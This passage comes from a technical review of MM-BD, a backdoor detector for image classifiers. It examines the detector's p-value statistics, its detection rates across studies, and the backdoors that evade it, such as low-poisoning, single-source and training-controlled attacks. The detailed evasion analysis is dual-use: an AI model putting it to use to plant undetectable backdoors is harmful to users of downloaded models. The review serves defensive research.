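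MM-BD does this with a *p*-value, the probability that a clean network's largest margin would be at least as large as the one observed. For a network with *K* classes, Wang and colleagues calculate it as follows:

1. Set aside the largest estimated margin, *r*.
2. Fit a gamma distribution to the other *K* − 1 margins. A gamma distribution covers only positive numbers and has a longer tail on the right. The fitted one, *H*₀, serves as the null distribution, the one expected for classes that are not backdoor targets.
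3. Find *H*₀(*r*), the probability that a single draw from this distribution is no larger than *r*.
4. Calculate *p* = 1 − *H*₀(*r*)ᴷ⁻¹.
5. If *p* is below 0.05, report a backdoor with that class as its target.

The exponent in step 4 accounts for the number of classes. Suppose a single class would exceed some margin only 1% of the time. Nine independent classes would all stay below it with probability 0.99⁹, or about 91%, so at least one would exceed it about 9% of the time.

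### An example with ten classes

Suppose that nine of ten classes have maximum margins of 17, 18, 18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 22 and 23. Their mean is 20 and their standard deviation is 2. The gamma distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives these results for the tenth class:

| Largest margin | Chance that one draw exceeds it | *p* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.9% | 0.08 | No backdoor reported |
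| 26 | 0.3% | 0.025 | Backdoor reported |
| 30 | 0.0006% | 0.00005 | Backdoor reported |

The cutoff is about 25.4, or 2.7 standard deviations above the mean.

A second class with a large margin can nearly prevent the test from detecting a backdoor. If one of the 22s were 28, the mean of the nine would rise only to 20.7, but the standard deviation would rise to 3.2. A largest margin of 30 would then give *p* = 0.04 instead of 0.00005, and the cutoff would rise to 29.7.

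This is also why step 1 sets the largest margin aside. The test comes from PT-RED, the detector for small additive triggers that Xiang, Miller and Kesidis presented in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019). For ten classes, PT-RED produces 90 figures, one for each pair of source and target. The researchers normally left the nine largest out of the fit, since a single target class could account for all nine. When they fitted the distribution to all 90, the detection rate in their three groups of attacked networks fell from 92–100% to 44–52%.

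### Is *p* uniform for clean networks?

Wang and colleagues write that *p* is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 when there is no attack. If so, a threshold of 0.05 would cause false alarms on exactly 5% of clean networks. This would be correct if the margins were independent draws from *H*₀ and the exponent matched the number of draws. But *H*₀ is an estimate, and removing the largest margin before fitting makes it too low.

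An exponential distribution, the simplest kind of gamma distribution, shows the size of this bias. Suppose that the ten margins of a clean network are independent exponential draws with a mean of 1. By a result of the mathematician Alfréd Rényi, on which *The Rényi Outlier Test* (2024) also relies, the largest of the ten averages

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 = 2.93.

The ten values sum to 10 on average and the largest averages 2.93, so the other nine average (10 − 2.93)/9 = 0.79. For a largest value of 2.93, the true distribution gives *p* = 0.39, while an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.79 gives *p* = 0.20. Using the lower mean therefore cuts the *p*-value of a typical maximum by about half, which makes it look more unusual than it is.

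This would raise the false alarm rate on clean networks from 5% to about 17% if the margins are exponentially distributed. With a fitted exponential, *p* is below 0.05 when the largest draw is more than 5.17 times the average of the other nine. The probability that one particular draw exceeds *c* times the average of nine others is 1/(1 + *c*/9)⁹, which is 1.7% for *c* = 5.17. Any of the ten draws could do this, and two hardly ever do at once, so the total probability is about ten times as large. For margins with a more bell-shaped distribution, like those in the ten-class example, a similar calculation gives a false alarm rate of roughly a quarter.

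*Comments on "Detecting Outliers in Gamma Distribution"* (2015) makes the general point that a valid *p*-value requires the null distribution of the test statistic itself. In the exponential case, raising the cutoff from 5.17 to 7.2 times the average would bring the false-alarm rate back to 5%. For a gamma distribution, the defender could find a better cutoff by drawing *K* values from the fitted distribution, running the whole test on them, including the removal of the largest, and repeating this thousands of times. The share of simulated clean networks with a *p* at least as low as the real network's is then a more accurate *p*-value.

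PT-RED also corrects for the possibility that some of the values it removes are ordinary ones. Fitting the rest as if a clean network never produced values that large would then be wrong, so Xiang and colleagues fit the distribution on the condition that every remaining value is below the smallest one removed. Wang and colleagues cite PT-RED for their test but describe no such condition. Adding it would make little difference when there really is a backdoor. In the ten-class example with a largest margin of 30, the fitted distribution has almost no probability above 30, so the condition would hardly change it.

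The *p*-values can also be too high, which makes false alarms rarer than the threshold implies. On 25 clean networks, PT-RED's *p*-values averaged 0.59 instead of 0.5, and its main version raised no false alarms even at a threshold of 0.2. Xiang and colleagues explain that few of the statistics from clean networks fell in the right-hand tail that a gamma distribution predicts. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, MM-BD raised false alarms on 4 of 30 clean networks (13%), which is more than the nominal 5% but less than the quarter predicted for bell-shaped margins. This suggests that MM-BD's margins may also have a shorter tail than a gamma distribution.

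### The exponent, and what the classes have in common

MM-BD's formula uses the power *K* − 1, although *r* is the largest of *K* margins. For *K* independent draws, the correct power is *K*, which Xiang, Miller and Kesidis used in *L-RED* (2020), a detector that also computes one statistic per class. The *K* − 1 probably comes from a version of the test in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Detection* (2020). That version computes *K* − 1 statistics for each possible target class, one for each source class, and checks whether the largest is abnormal.

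The difference is small and matters far less than the bias from removing the largest value. For ten classes, a largest margin of 25 gives *p* = 0.09 with the power 10 and 0.08 with the power 9. If *H*₀ were exactly right, the smaller power would raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to 5.5%.

Treating the classes as independent is harder to justify, because they share every layer except the last and each margin subtracts the logit of another class. Some of this dependence is harmless. If a network's logits are all twice as large as usual, every margin doubles and *p* stays the same.

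Other kinds of dependence do affect the test. In an extreme case, the ten classes might form five pairs of very similar classes, with the same margin within each pair. There would then be only five independent chances of a large value, so the test would be too cautious, giving *p* = 0.025 for a margin of 26 when the correct value is 0.014. The null distribution would also be less reliable, because it would be estimated from about half as many independent values.

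The formula also assumes that the clean classes' margins differ only by chance. But some classes may have naturally large margins, and the search may come closer to the true maximum for some classes than for others. In either case, a low *p* can correctly show that one class is unusual without being evidence of a backdoor.

### Choosing the threshold

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more backdoors. Wang and colleagues measured both rates on their CIFAR-10 networks:

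| Threshold for *p* | False alarms on clean networks | Backdoors detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11.3% | 91.3% |
| 0.02 | 11.3% | 88.0% |
| 0.01 | 6.7% | 85.3% |
| 0.005 | 0% | 82.3% |

If *p* were uniform, the false-alarm rate would equal the threshold, but at 0.01 it is more than six times as high. (The 11.3% in the first row also differs slightly from the 13% in the main experiment.)

Lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 removed all the false alarms and lowered the detection rate by only nine percentage points. The ten-class example may explain why the drop was so small. The stricter threshold raises the cutoff there only from 25.4 to 27.2, and a strong backdoor can push the target class's margin well past both.

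The right threshold depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose a company checks 1,000 downloaded networks and 10 of them have backdoors. At a threshold of 0.05, the measured rates imply about 9 correct detections and 112 false alarms, so more than nine out of ten alarms would be false. At 0.005, there would be about 8 correct detections and, if the measured rate held, no false alarms.

That last figure is uncertain, because a detector that raises no false alarms on 30 clean networks could still have a true false-alarm rate of almost 10%. The defender also can't check which threshold suits a new task, because that would require clean networks for that task. Wang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.05 in all their other experiments.

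### Why a small number of classes is a problem

On CIFAR-10, MM-BD has only nine margins for estimating the null distribution. Xiang and colleagues had criticised Neural Cleanse for the same limitation in the PT-RED paper, writing that having only *K* − 1 null values might make its conclusions unreliable. When the IEEE symposium accepted the MM-BD paper, the reviewers listed the high false-positive rate on datasets with few classes as a concern.

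With nine values, the estimate of the standard deviation is typically off by about a quarter. If the true value is 2, the estimate might be 1.5 for one network and 2.5 for another. For a largest margin of 26 and a mean of 20, *p* is 0.001 with an estimate of 1.5 and 0.11 with an estimate of 2.5. With 99 values, the typical error is only about 7%.

The bias from removing the largest value also shrinks as the number of classes grows, because one value makes less difference to the average of the rest. For exponential margins and a threshold of 0.05, the calculation gives these false-alarm rates:

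| Classes | False alarms |
|---|---|
| 10 | 17% |
| 43 | 8% |
| 100 | 7% |
| 200 | 6% |

The test does not work for a network with two classes, because setting the larger margin aside leaves only one value, which is not enough to estimate a spread.

One would therefore expect fewer false alarms on datasets with more classes. Wang and colleagues found this on two of their three larger datasets, but Yang and colleagues did not find it on either of theirs:

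| Dataset | False alarms, Wang and colleagues | False alarms, Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 13% | 14% |
| GTSRB (43 classes) | 10% | 24% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0% | – |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes, or 40 for Yang and colleagues) | 0% | 22% |

These samples are small. Yang and colleagues had only ten clean networks per dataset, as did Wang and colleagues for TinyImageNet. Still, a false-alarm rate above 20% with 40 or more classes is much higher than the roughly 8% that the exponential calculation gives. The more likely cause is that the classes differ, as Wang and colleagues suggest for GTSRB, where some traffic signs have many more training pictures than others. Having more classes improves the estimate of the null distribution, but it also makes it more likely that one class will be unusual for a reason other than a backdoor.

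### Several target classes

MM-BD's test is designed to find one outlier among ordinary classes. If a network has two target classes, the test sets one aside and counts the other as ordinary. In the ten-class example, if one of the 22s is changed to 30 and the tenth class also has a margin of 30, *p* is 0.11 and the test detects neither target. With only one of these targets, *p* would be 0.00005.

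The defender could leave out more than one value. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks Against Point Cloud Classifiers* (2021) describes a related test for networks that classify three-dimensional scans. In that test, one target class can produce several abnormal values, one for each source class, so the test leaves out a chosen number of the largest. With only ten values, leaving out two would require a larger correction, because removing the two largest of ten exponential draws lowers the average of the rest to 0.64, compared with 0.79 after removing one. The defender also has to guess the number of target classes.

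An all-to-all attack backdoors every class, leaving no ordinary classes for comparison. If it raises every margin by half, the ratios between the margins stay the same and *p* does not change. No test that only compares the classes with each other can detect such an attack, however large the margins are. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and call the problem ill-posed.

The margins themselves still contain evidence of the attack. Wang and colleagues trained ten CIFAR-10 networks in which every class was the target for one randomly chosen source class, with a different noise patch for each pair. They compared the maximum margins of these target classes with those from ten clean networks. For each possible threshold, they plotted the share of target classes with margins above it against the share of clean classes with margins above it.

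For false-positive rates up to 0.25, the area under this curve was 0.247. Perfect separation would give 0.25, and guessing would give about 0.03. Over this range, the thresholds therefore detected an average of 98.8% of the target classes. This is strong evidence that an all-to-all patch attack raises every class's maximum margin, although it comes from only one kind of trigger and one dataset.

It also requires something that MM-BD's defender is not supposed to have, clean networks for the same task. With such networks, the defender would not need a gamma distribution at all. The standard approach is conformal prediction, which ranks the new network's figure among those of the clean ones. If *m* out of *n* clean networks have a figure at least as large, then

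*p* = (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 1).

This is valid for a distribution of any shape, as long as the new network, if clean, is comparable to the others. The defender could, for example, use the average of each network's maximum margins, which an all-to-all attack should raise. But with ten clean networks, *p* can't be lower than 1/11, or about 0.09, and a threshold of 0.05 requires at least 19 clean networks. Xiang, Xiong and Li's *CBD* uses an adjustable form of conformal prediction with a different statistic, and derives conditions under which its detector is guaranteed to find a backdoor.

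### A contest entry with an exponential null

In the Rayan AI Contest, an international competition that Sharif University of Technology hosted, one task was to tell backdoored image classifiers from clean ones. Entrants had a small set of clean pictures, equal to 1% of the training data, and one minute of computing time per network. Nafisi, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2025), in *No Trust Issues Here*, describe an entry that started from MM-BD and changed both the search and the test:

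1. For each class, take a batch of clean pictures, enlarge them to 128 by 128 pixels and run them through the first few layers of the network.
2. Adjust the resulting activations for 100 steps to maximise the network's confidence in that class.
3. Score each class by the maximum confidence reached, with a penalty for large activations of the other classes. Set the largest score aside and fit an exponential distribution to the rest.
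4. Report a backdoor if the *p*-value of the largest score is below 0.08.

The entry classified 78% of the networks correctly and came second, one percentage point behind the winner. Nafisi and colleagues give plain MM-BD's accuracy as about 60%. They don't report false alarms and missed backdoors separately, so the 78% isn't directly comparable with MM-BD's detection rates.

They tried all the candidate distributions in SciPy, a standard software library, and chose the exponential because it separated clean and backdoored networks best. This doesn't mean the scores follow an exponential distribution. An exponential that starts at zero has a standard deviation equal to its mean, so it would fit the margins in the ten-class example very badly, because their standard deviation is much smaller than their mean. Under that exponential, a margin of 30 or more would have a 22% chance. If the distribution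 instead started at 17, the smallest of the nine margins, the chance would be 1.3%, so the starting point alone can change whether the largest margin is judged abnormal.

The 0.08 threshold is also not the false-alarm rate. Nafisi and colleagues describe the *p*-value as that of a single score under the fitted distribution, without raising the cumulative probability to a power to account for the number of classes. Even if the distribution were exactly right, the largest of ten independent scores would have a *p*-value below 0.08 in 57% of clean networks. The threshold is better understood as a setting that worked on the contest's networks. The entry also used clean pictures and searched activations instead of pixels, so its result does not show how much of the improvement came from the exponential distribution.

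## Detection rates against strong backdoors

MM-BD's best-known detection rates come from the original paper by Wang and colleagues, released as a preprint in 2022 and published at a conference in 2024. They tested the method against strong backdoors. On CIFAR-10, they added between 500 and 2,000 poisoned images to a training set of 50,000, and every type of attack worked on more than 91% of triggered images on average. Later tests by other groups, on a wider range of networks, gave much less consistent results.

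### The original tests

Wang and colleagues used one architecture per dataset: ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, VGG-16 for CIFAR-100, MobileNet for GTSRB traffic signs and ResNet-34 for TinyImageNet. For most attack types, they trained 30 backdoored networks, each with a randomly chosen target class, and they trained 30 clean networks per dataset for comparison. TinyImageNet networks take a long time to train, so they trained only ten of each for that dataset. A detection counted only if the *p*-value was below 0.05 and the class with the largest margin was the true target.

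The five triggers were the faint chessboard, the single brightened pixel, the noise patch, the blended patch and a 3 by 3 patch in one colour. On CIFAR-10, the researchers tried each trigger with one source class and with all nine classes except the target. On CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, they used every class except the target as a source, because a single class has too few images to plant a working backdoor.

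| Trigger | CIFAR-10, one source | CIFAR-10, all sources | CIFAR-100, all sources | GTSRB, all sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint chessboard | 86.7% | 90% | 60% | 73.3% |
| Single pixel | 83.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise patch | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One-colour patch | 76.7% | 100% | 90% | 86.7% |
| Blended patch | 86.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The figures for the chessboard and the blended patch on CIFAR-100, and for the noise patch on GTSRB, come from only ten networks each. On TinyImageNet, MM-BD detected nine of ten noise-patch backdoors, each with ten source classes, and correctly classified all ten clean networks as clean. On CIFAR-10, it did so for 86.7% of the clean networks.

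MM-BD detected 274 of the 300 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. It detected 147 of the 150 in which every class was a source, but only 127 of the 150 with a single source class. A likely reason is that a trigger that only has to turn frogs into deer must raise the deer logit above the frog logit but need not suppress the truck logit, and the margin depends on the largest logit among the other classes.

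Wang and colleagues describe detection performance as largely independent of the trigger type. This is fair for CIFAR-10 but less so for the other datasets, where the chessboard trigger was clearly harder to detect than the rest. The chessboard's 60% detection rate on CIFAR-100 appears only in the paper's appendix, since the main comparison omits that trigger for CIFAR-100.

### Compared with specialised detectors

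The same networks allow a comparison with Neural Cleanse, PT-RED and ABS, which each suit particular triggers. These are the CIFAR-10 results, with attacks from one source class and from all of them combined:

| Detector | Suited to | Patches | Additive triggers | Blended patch | Clean networks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Patches | 89% | 65% | 35% | 57% |
| PT-RED | Additive triggers | 19% | 98% | 55% | 77% |
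| ABS | Patches, blended patterns | 66% | 60% | 85% | 93% |
| MM-BD | No particular type | 92% | 90% | 93% | 87% |

The gain from not assuming a trigger type is clearest in the worst cases. Across the ten combinations of trigger and source classes, MM-BD's lowest detection rate was 77%, compared with 33% for Neural Cleanse, 27% for ABS and 13% for PT-RED.

A defender could try to cover more triggers by running two specialised detectors and raising an alarm if either one does. Combined this way, PT-RED and ABS detected 86% of the backdoors, compared with 91% for MM-BD, and raised false alarms on a third of the clean networks.

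Wang and colleagues also tested META, which trains a second network on a large collection of examples to recognise backdoored networks. It detected 83% of the noise patches but at most 10% of the single-pixel triggers, which were unlike the triggers in its training examples.

MM-BD's inventors ran this comparison, but they favoured the competitors by picking the threshold that gave each competing detector its best results while keeping MM-BD's at 0.05. The other three detectors in the table also had clean images, from one per class for ABS to 100 per class for PT-RED.

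Specialised detectors still did better than MM-BD on some of the triggers they suit. PT-RED found 117 of the 120 additive backdoors on CIFAR-10, compared with 108 for MM-BD, and all 30 chessboard backdoors on GTSRB, compared with 22. Neural Cleanse found 27 of the 30 one-colour patches with a single source class, and MM-BD found 23. A defender who has clean images and good reason to expect a faint additive trigger would do better with PT-RED, but would get more false alarms.

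### Warped and input-specific triggers, private training and speech

Warped and input-specific triggers are a harder test of whether a detector works regardless of trigger type, because neither has a single pattern that the detector could reconstruct. Wang and colleagues trained ten CIFAR-10 networks with each type of trigger, poisoning 10% of the training set. MM-BD detected all ten warped backdoors and eight of the ten input-specific ones. It also detected all ten clean-label backdoors that worked 94% of the time, and eight of the ten that worked 88% of the time.

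With samples this small, the true rates could be a good deal lower. A detector that finds 74% of warped backdoors in the long run would find all ten in a sample of ten about one time in 20. A detector that finds half of input-specific backdoors would find at least eight of ten about as often.

Yang and colleagues have since tested MM-BD on new networks, again with 10% of the training set poisoned. They trained ten networks per attack and ran the detector five times on each. It detected 98% of warped backdoors, 88% of input-specific ones and 78% of clean-label ones, which agrees well with the original figures, but only 66% of those triggered by reducing the number of colours in the picture. In further tests, it detected every backdoor that used faint wave-like stripes, 76% of those that imitated a reflection in glass, and 90% of those with ten different triggers for the same target. These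 results are useful confirmation but not independent, because Yang's two co-authors, David Miller and George Kesidis, also helped to invent MM-BD.

MM-BD detected all five patch backdoors in the test on differentially private training, but the test covered only a mild form of such training. Wang and colleagues kept the added noise low because more noise made the backdoor itself stop working. Five successes in five trials are also compatible with a true detection rate of about 55%.

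MM-BD can also work on sound, since a recording is a list of numbers that gradient ascent can adjust like pixels. The test networks recognised short spoken commands, each recorded as 8,000 sound samples. The trigger replaced 40 of those samples, or 0.5% of the recording, and worked 99.4% of the time. MM-BD detected all ten backdoored networks and flagged none of the ten clean ones. It did less well on three-dimensional point clouds.

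### Independent evaluations

Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, tested MM-BD on four datasets and four architectures, with patch, blended and warped triggers. They asked only whether the true target class came first in MM-BD's ranking, without requiring the *p*-value to be low enough to raise an alarm. This is an easier standard than the one in the original paper. The target came first in 80% of about 90 networks:

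| Dataset | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 | DenseNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 33% | 100% | 83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| GTSRB | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST | 83% | 83% | 100% | 67% |

The error margins imply about six networks per cell, so most of the differences could be due to chance. The failures on VGG-19 are less likely to be due to chance. On GTSRB, the target class never had the largest margin in these networks, although the attacks should have made it easier to find. They poisoned 20% of the training set, and a class with many more examples tends to have a larger margin even without a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the poisoning left the target class with about 28% of all the examples and each other class with about 8%.

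The comparison with trigger reconstruction was also closer than in the original paper. K-Arm, a faster successor to Neural Cleanse that uses clean images, ranked the target first in 79.6% of the networks, almost the same as MM-BD. The two methods often failed on different networks. K-Arm ranked the target first in every GTSRB network but in only half of the CIFAR-100 networks, where MM-BD always succeeded. On vision transformers the two had identical success rates, and both missed some targets on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Neural Cleanse had an overall success rate of 35%.

 

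Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ArcGen*, used the AUC to measure how well MM-BD's scores separate networks with patch backdoors from clean ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC does not depend on a threshold, so a badly chosen threshold cannot explain a low value.

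| Dataset | SENet-18 | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | ShuffleNetV2 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| GTSRB | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| MNIST | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this agrees with the original paper. In that paper, MM-BD detected 95% of noise patches and raised false alarms on 13% of clean networks, which implies an AUC of at least 0.82. For EfficientNet-B0 on the same dataset, MM-BD did no better than guessing.

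Both groups were presenting rival detectors, so they had little reason to get the best possible results from MM-BD. But MM-BD did well in their tests of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which suggests that its poor results elsewhere are not simply due to a faulty implementation.

Architecture alone can't explain when the method works. For ResNet-18 on GTSRB, MM-BD separated backdoored from clean networks almost perfectly in the *ArcGen* tests, but Arazzi and Nocera found that it ranked the target class first in only half of their networks. The two evaluations used different triggers and poisoning rates, either of which could matter, but Arazzi and Nocera's result comes from only about six networks. Both evaluations support the original rates for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. But MM-BD did much worse in the HTell benchmark described earlier, so a defender can't expect any single detection rate on other networks.

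### Larger models, more classes and other training recipes

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that more than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They also ran 16 defences, but not MM-BD, so the review neither confirms nor contradicts its detection rates. The results still give reason not to extrapolate from small datasets, because on ImageNet-1K only one defence, which screens the data before training, stopped the attacks while keeping the network accurate.

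The largest of the original MM-BD tests used 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels, and covered only one trigger and 20 networks. None of the ten clean networks caused a false alarm, but a sample that small is also consistent with a true false-alarm rate of 26%. All the tests with a single source class used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Such attacks may be more attractive in systems with many classes, such as face recognition, where an attacker may want the network to mistake one particular person for another.

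Large pre-trained models are a more immediate concern, because many developers adapt an existing model instead of training one from scratch. The *ArcGen* experiments included three pre-trained vision transformers, on full-sized pictures from ten ImageNet classes. MM-BD's AUC was between 0.47 and 0.53, about the same as random guessing. Pre-training may not be the only cause. Yang and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 without pre-training, and MM-BD detected 42% of the patch backdoors, compared with 68% in VGG-16 networks.

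The training recipe could affect detection even when the architecture and dataset stay the same. Wang and colleagues trained their main networks for 50 to 100 passes through the data with the Adam optimiser. Other developers may train for longer, distort the pictures at random during training, or use weight decay, which penalises large weights. If a recipe limits a network's response to the trigger more than its response to ordinary features, the target class's margin may no longer stand out. A researcher could check this by training one architecture on the same poisoned data with several recipes and comparing the margins of networks whose backdoors work equally well.

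## Backdoors that leave no outlying margin

MM-BD's high detection rates were measured mostly on backdoors that worked almost every time and that the attacker planted with hundreds or thousands of images. A weaker backdoor leaves a smaller excess margin, and some very reliable backdoors leave almost none.

### Weak backdoors

Wang and colleagues varied the strength of a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 by poisoning different shares of the target class. They trained ten networks at each setting:

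| Share of the target class poisoned | Attack success rate | Backdoors detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 11% | 1 of 10 |
| 1.5% | 65% | 6 of 10 |
| 6% | 88% | 8 of 10 |
| 25% | 94% | 10 of 10 |

Missing a backdoor that works 11% of the time does little harm, but MM-BD missed four of the ten that work 65% of the time, which an attacker who can try several pictures could easily exploit.

A weak trigger adds less to the margin because it only has to flip the easiest pictures. Suppose that on clean pictures from other classes, the true class's score leads deer's by an amount spread evenly between 1 and 8. A trigger that raises deer's score by 1.8 relative to the true class flips 11% of these pictures, one that raises it by 5.6 flips 66%, and one that raises it by 7.6 flips 94%. In the earlier ten-class example, the ordinary margins averaged 20 and the cutoff was about 25.4. If the search could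 add each trigger's whole contribution to an ordinary deer margin of 20, the weakest backdoor would give a margin of 21.8, which looks ordinary. The middle one would be borderline at 25.6, and the strongest would stand out at 27.6.

A high success rate does not guarantee detection. If the top class led deer by only 1 to 4 on clean pictures, a trigger that added slightly more than 4 to deer's margin would flip all of them to deer. Deer's maximum margin would then be about 24, below the cutoff.

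### Reliable backdoors from few poisoned pictures

In their December 2025 evaluation, Yang and colleagues gave each attack the lowest poisoning rate at which the backdoor still worked about 90% of the time. Over ten networks per attack and five seeds per network, plain MM-BD detected these shares of the CIFAR-10 backdoors:

| Trigger | Detected, all source classes | Detected, one source class | Attack success, one source class |
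|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 82% | 66% | 92% |
| Single pixel | 100% | 68% | 93% |
| Blended patch | 98% | 52% | 91% |
| Chessboard | 100% | 32% | 91% |
| Input-specific | 76% | 10% | 87% |
| Warped | 90% | 0% | 91% |
| Fewer colours | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The last row shows most clearly that a backdoor can work reliably and still escape detection. With every class as a source and 1% of the training set poisoned, the trigger that reduces the number of colours worked 99.6% of the time, but MM-BD detected none of these backdoors. At a poisoning rate of 10%, it detected 66%. The success rate was already close to 100%, so the extra poisoned samples probably increased the target class's margin without making the backdoor noticeably more reliable.

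Clean-label backdoors can also work reliably without leaving an outlying margin. Those of Yang and colleagues worked 88.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as those in the third row of Wang and colleagues' series, but MM-BD detected 30% of them, compared with eight of ten in the earlier series. In *Checkerboard*'s experiments, the 2026 clean-label attack worked about 96% of the time on CIFAR-10, yet the target class's maximum margin lay within the range of the other classes.

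The number of poisoned pictures matters partly because each one pushes up the target class's logit during training. Both teams trained their CIFAR-10 networks on batches of 128 pictures. With 50 poisoned pictures in a training set of 50,000, about 12% of batches contain at least one, compared with about 72% when there are 500. A few poisoned pictures can be enough to teach the network the trigger, but they give training fewer chances to enlarge the margin further.

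The poisoning rate does not explain the whole drop in detection, however. These are the results of the two teams for attacks with one source class:

| Trigger | Poisoned pictures, Wang and colleagues | Detected | Poisoned pictures, Yang and colleagues | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 500 | 90% | 50 | 66% |
| Chessboard | 2,000 | 87% | 100 | 32% |
| Blended patch | 1,000 | 87% | 1,000 | 52% |
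| Single pixel | 1,000 | 83% | 1,500 | 68% |

Detection fell for the blended patch even though the number of poisoned pictures was the same, and for the single pixel even though the number was higher. Yang and colleagues trained for 100 passes through the data instead of 60, which may have changed the margins. They also used only ten networks per attack, compared with 30 in the original tests, so chance could account for some of the difference.

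The attacks from all source classes are harder to compare. For the patch, chessboard, single-pixel and blended triggers, Yang and colleagues list the same success rates and clean accuracies as the original paper, to two decimal places, but state different poisoning rates. Newly trained networks would be very unlikely to reproduce all eight figures by chance, so it is unclear how well these backdoors worked at the stated rates. The figures for attacks from one source class do not have this problem.

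Arazzi and Nocera argue more generally that a network's behaviour is separate from what it has absorbed in its weights, so a backdoor can strongly affect predictions while leaving only a faint trace inside the network.

### Backdoors confined to one source class

A backdoor with a single source class can work without suppressing any other rival, so it need not add much to the target's maximum margin. In practice, MM-BD benefits from the fact that these backdoors usually spill over into other classes. Yang and colleagues reduced this spillover by including some triggered pictures from the other classes with their correct labels. The backdoors still worked 92% to 94% of the time on the source class, but MM-BD detected far fewer of them:

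| Trigger | Spillover, ordinary attack | Spillover, confined attack | Detected, ordinary attack | Detected, confined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 54% | 25% | 66% | 40% |
| Single pixel | 36% | 4% | 68% | 20% |
| Blended patch | 42% | 6% | 52% | 12% |
| Chessboard | 58% | 24% | 32% | 0% |

The linear argument helps to explain the drop. It showed that an additive trigger *v* must raise the target *t* relative to the source *s* by at least 2τ, where τ is the smallest margin in training. Now let *x* be a clean truck, and suppose that its triggered copy keeps the label "truck", written *k*. The copy must also have a margin of at least τ:

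*w*(*k*)·(*x* + *v*) − *w*(*t*)·(*x* + *v*) ≥ τ.

Rearranging this gives

*w*(*t*)·*v* − *w*(*k*)·*v* ≤ [*w*(*k*)·*x* − *w*(*t*)·*x*] − τ.

The right-hand side is truck's lead over deer in the clean picture, minus τ. If τ is 1 and truck leads by 5, the trigger can raise deer relative to truck by at most 4. If truck leads by only 1 in another truck picture, the trigger cannot raise deer relative to truck at all, but it must still raise deer by at least 2 relative to frog. Because the margin subtracts the largest rival logit, a single rival like truck can cancel the trigger's contribution.

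A deep network can instead respond to the patch only when the picture also looks like a frog. A search for the largest deer margin would then gain little from the patch, because it would also have to add frog features, which raise the frog logit. This explanation is an inference, since Yang and colleagues report detection rates but not margins.

Most of their other results fit this pattern. The warped and fewer-colours backdoors with one source class affected at most 4% of the pictures from other classes even without the extra step, and MM-BD found none of them. The chessboard trigger fits less well. Its ordinary version spilled over more than any other trigger but was harder to detect than the three local ones, perhaps because it used only about 100 poisoned pictures.

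Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on datasets with more classes, using seven source classes. On traffic signs, confining the noise patch cut the spillover from 99% to 7% and detection from 70% to 40%. On 40 classes of TinyImageNet, the spillover fell from 90% to 34% and detection from 96% to 60%. For the blended patch on traffic signs, detection instead rose from 52% to 68%, but the spillover was only 11% before confinement.

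Detection also depended on architecture. On CIFAR-10, MM-BD detected none of the confined patch backdoors in VGG-16 networks or vision transformers. The CSO penalty raises these detection rates but still misses many confined backdoors.

### Attackers who control training

The attackers discussed so far could only add or alter training examples. An attacker who trains the whole network can make the target class's maximum margin look ordinary. Wang and colleagues showed this with the network mentioned earlier, whose backdoor worked 96% of the time. Their own detector, MM-BD, gave it a *p*-value of 0.34 and so did not flag it.

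Avoiding an outlying margin lowered the network's accuracy and took more computing time. The network classified 88.75% of clean pictures correctly, compared with about 91% for ordinary backdoored networks. The additional training took 642 minutes, while training a network normally took 35. A faster version took 62 minutes but weakened the backdoor more.

Wang and colleagues present the attack's computing time and lost accuracy as a sign that MM-BD is hard to defeat. But 642 minutes on one consumer graphics card is not much for an attacker with a valuable target. A buyer is also unlikely to notice a loss of two or three percentage points of accuracy without a clean network for comparison. The conference reviewers listed "Not robust against adaptive attacks" among their concerns, and Wang and colleagues accepted the review without changes.

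A defender with some clean pictures can still use activation ceilings against these backdoors. When Wang and colleagues applied their ceilings to networks produced by the less demanding method, the average attack success rate fell to 2.3%, with 85.8% accuracy on clean pictures. A defender who applies the ceilings only after an alarm from MM-BD would not get this benefit.

An attacker may be able to evade MM-BD without knowing about it. Yang and colleagues tested two published attacks in which the attacker controls training and makes the network's internal representations of triggered pictures resemble those of clean ones. MM-BD detected 4% of the backdoors from one attack and none from the other, which dates from 2020, two years before MM-BD.

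### Detection as a hypothesis test

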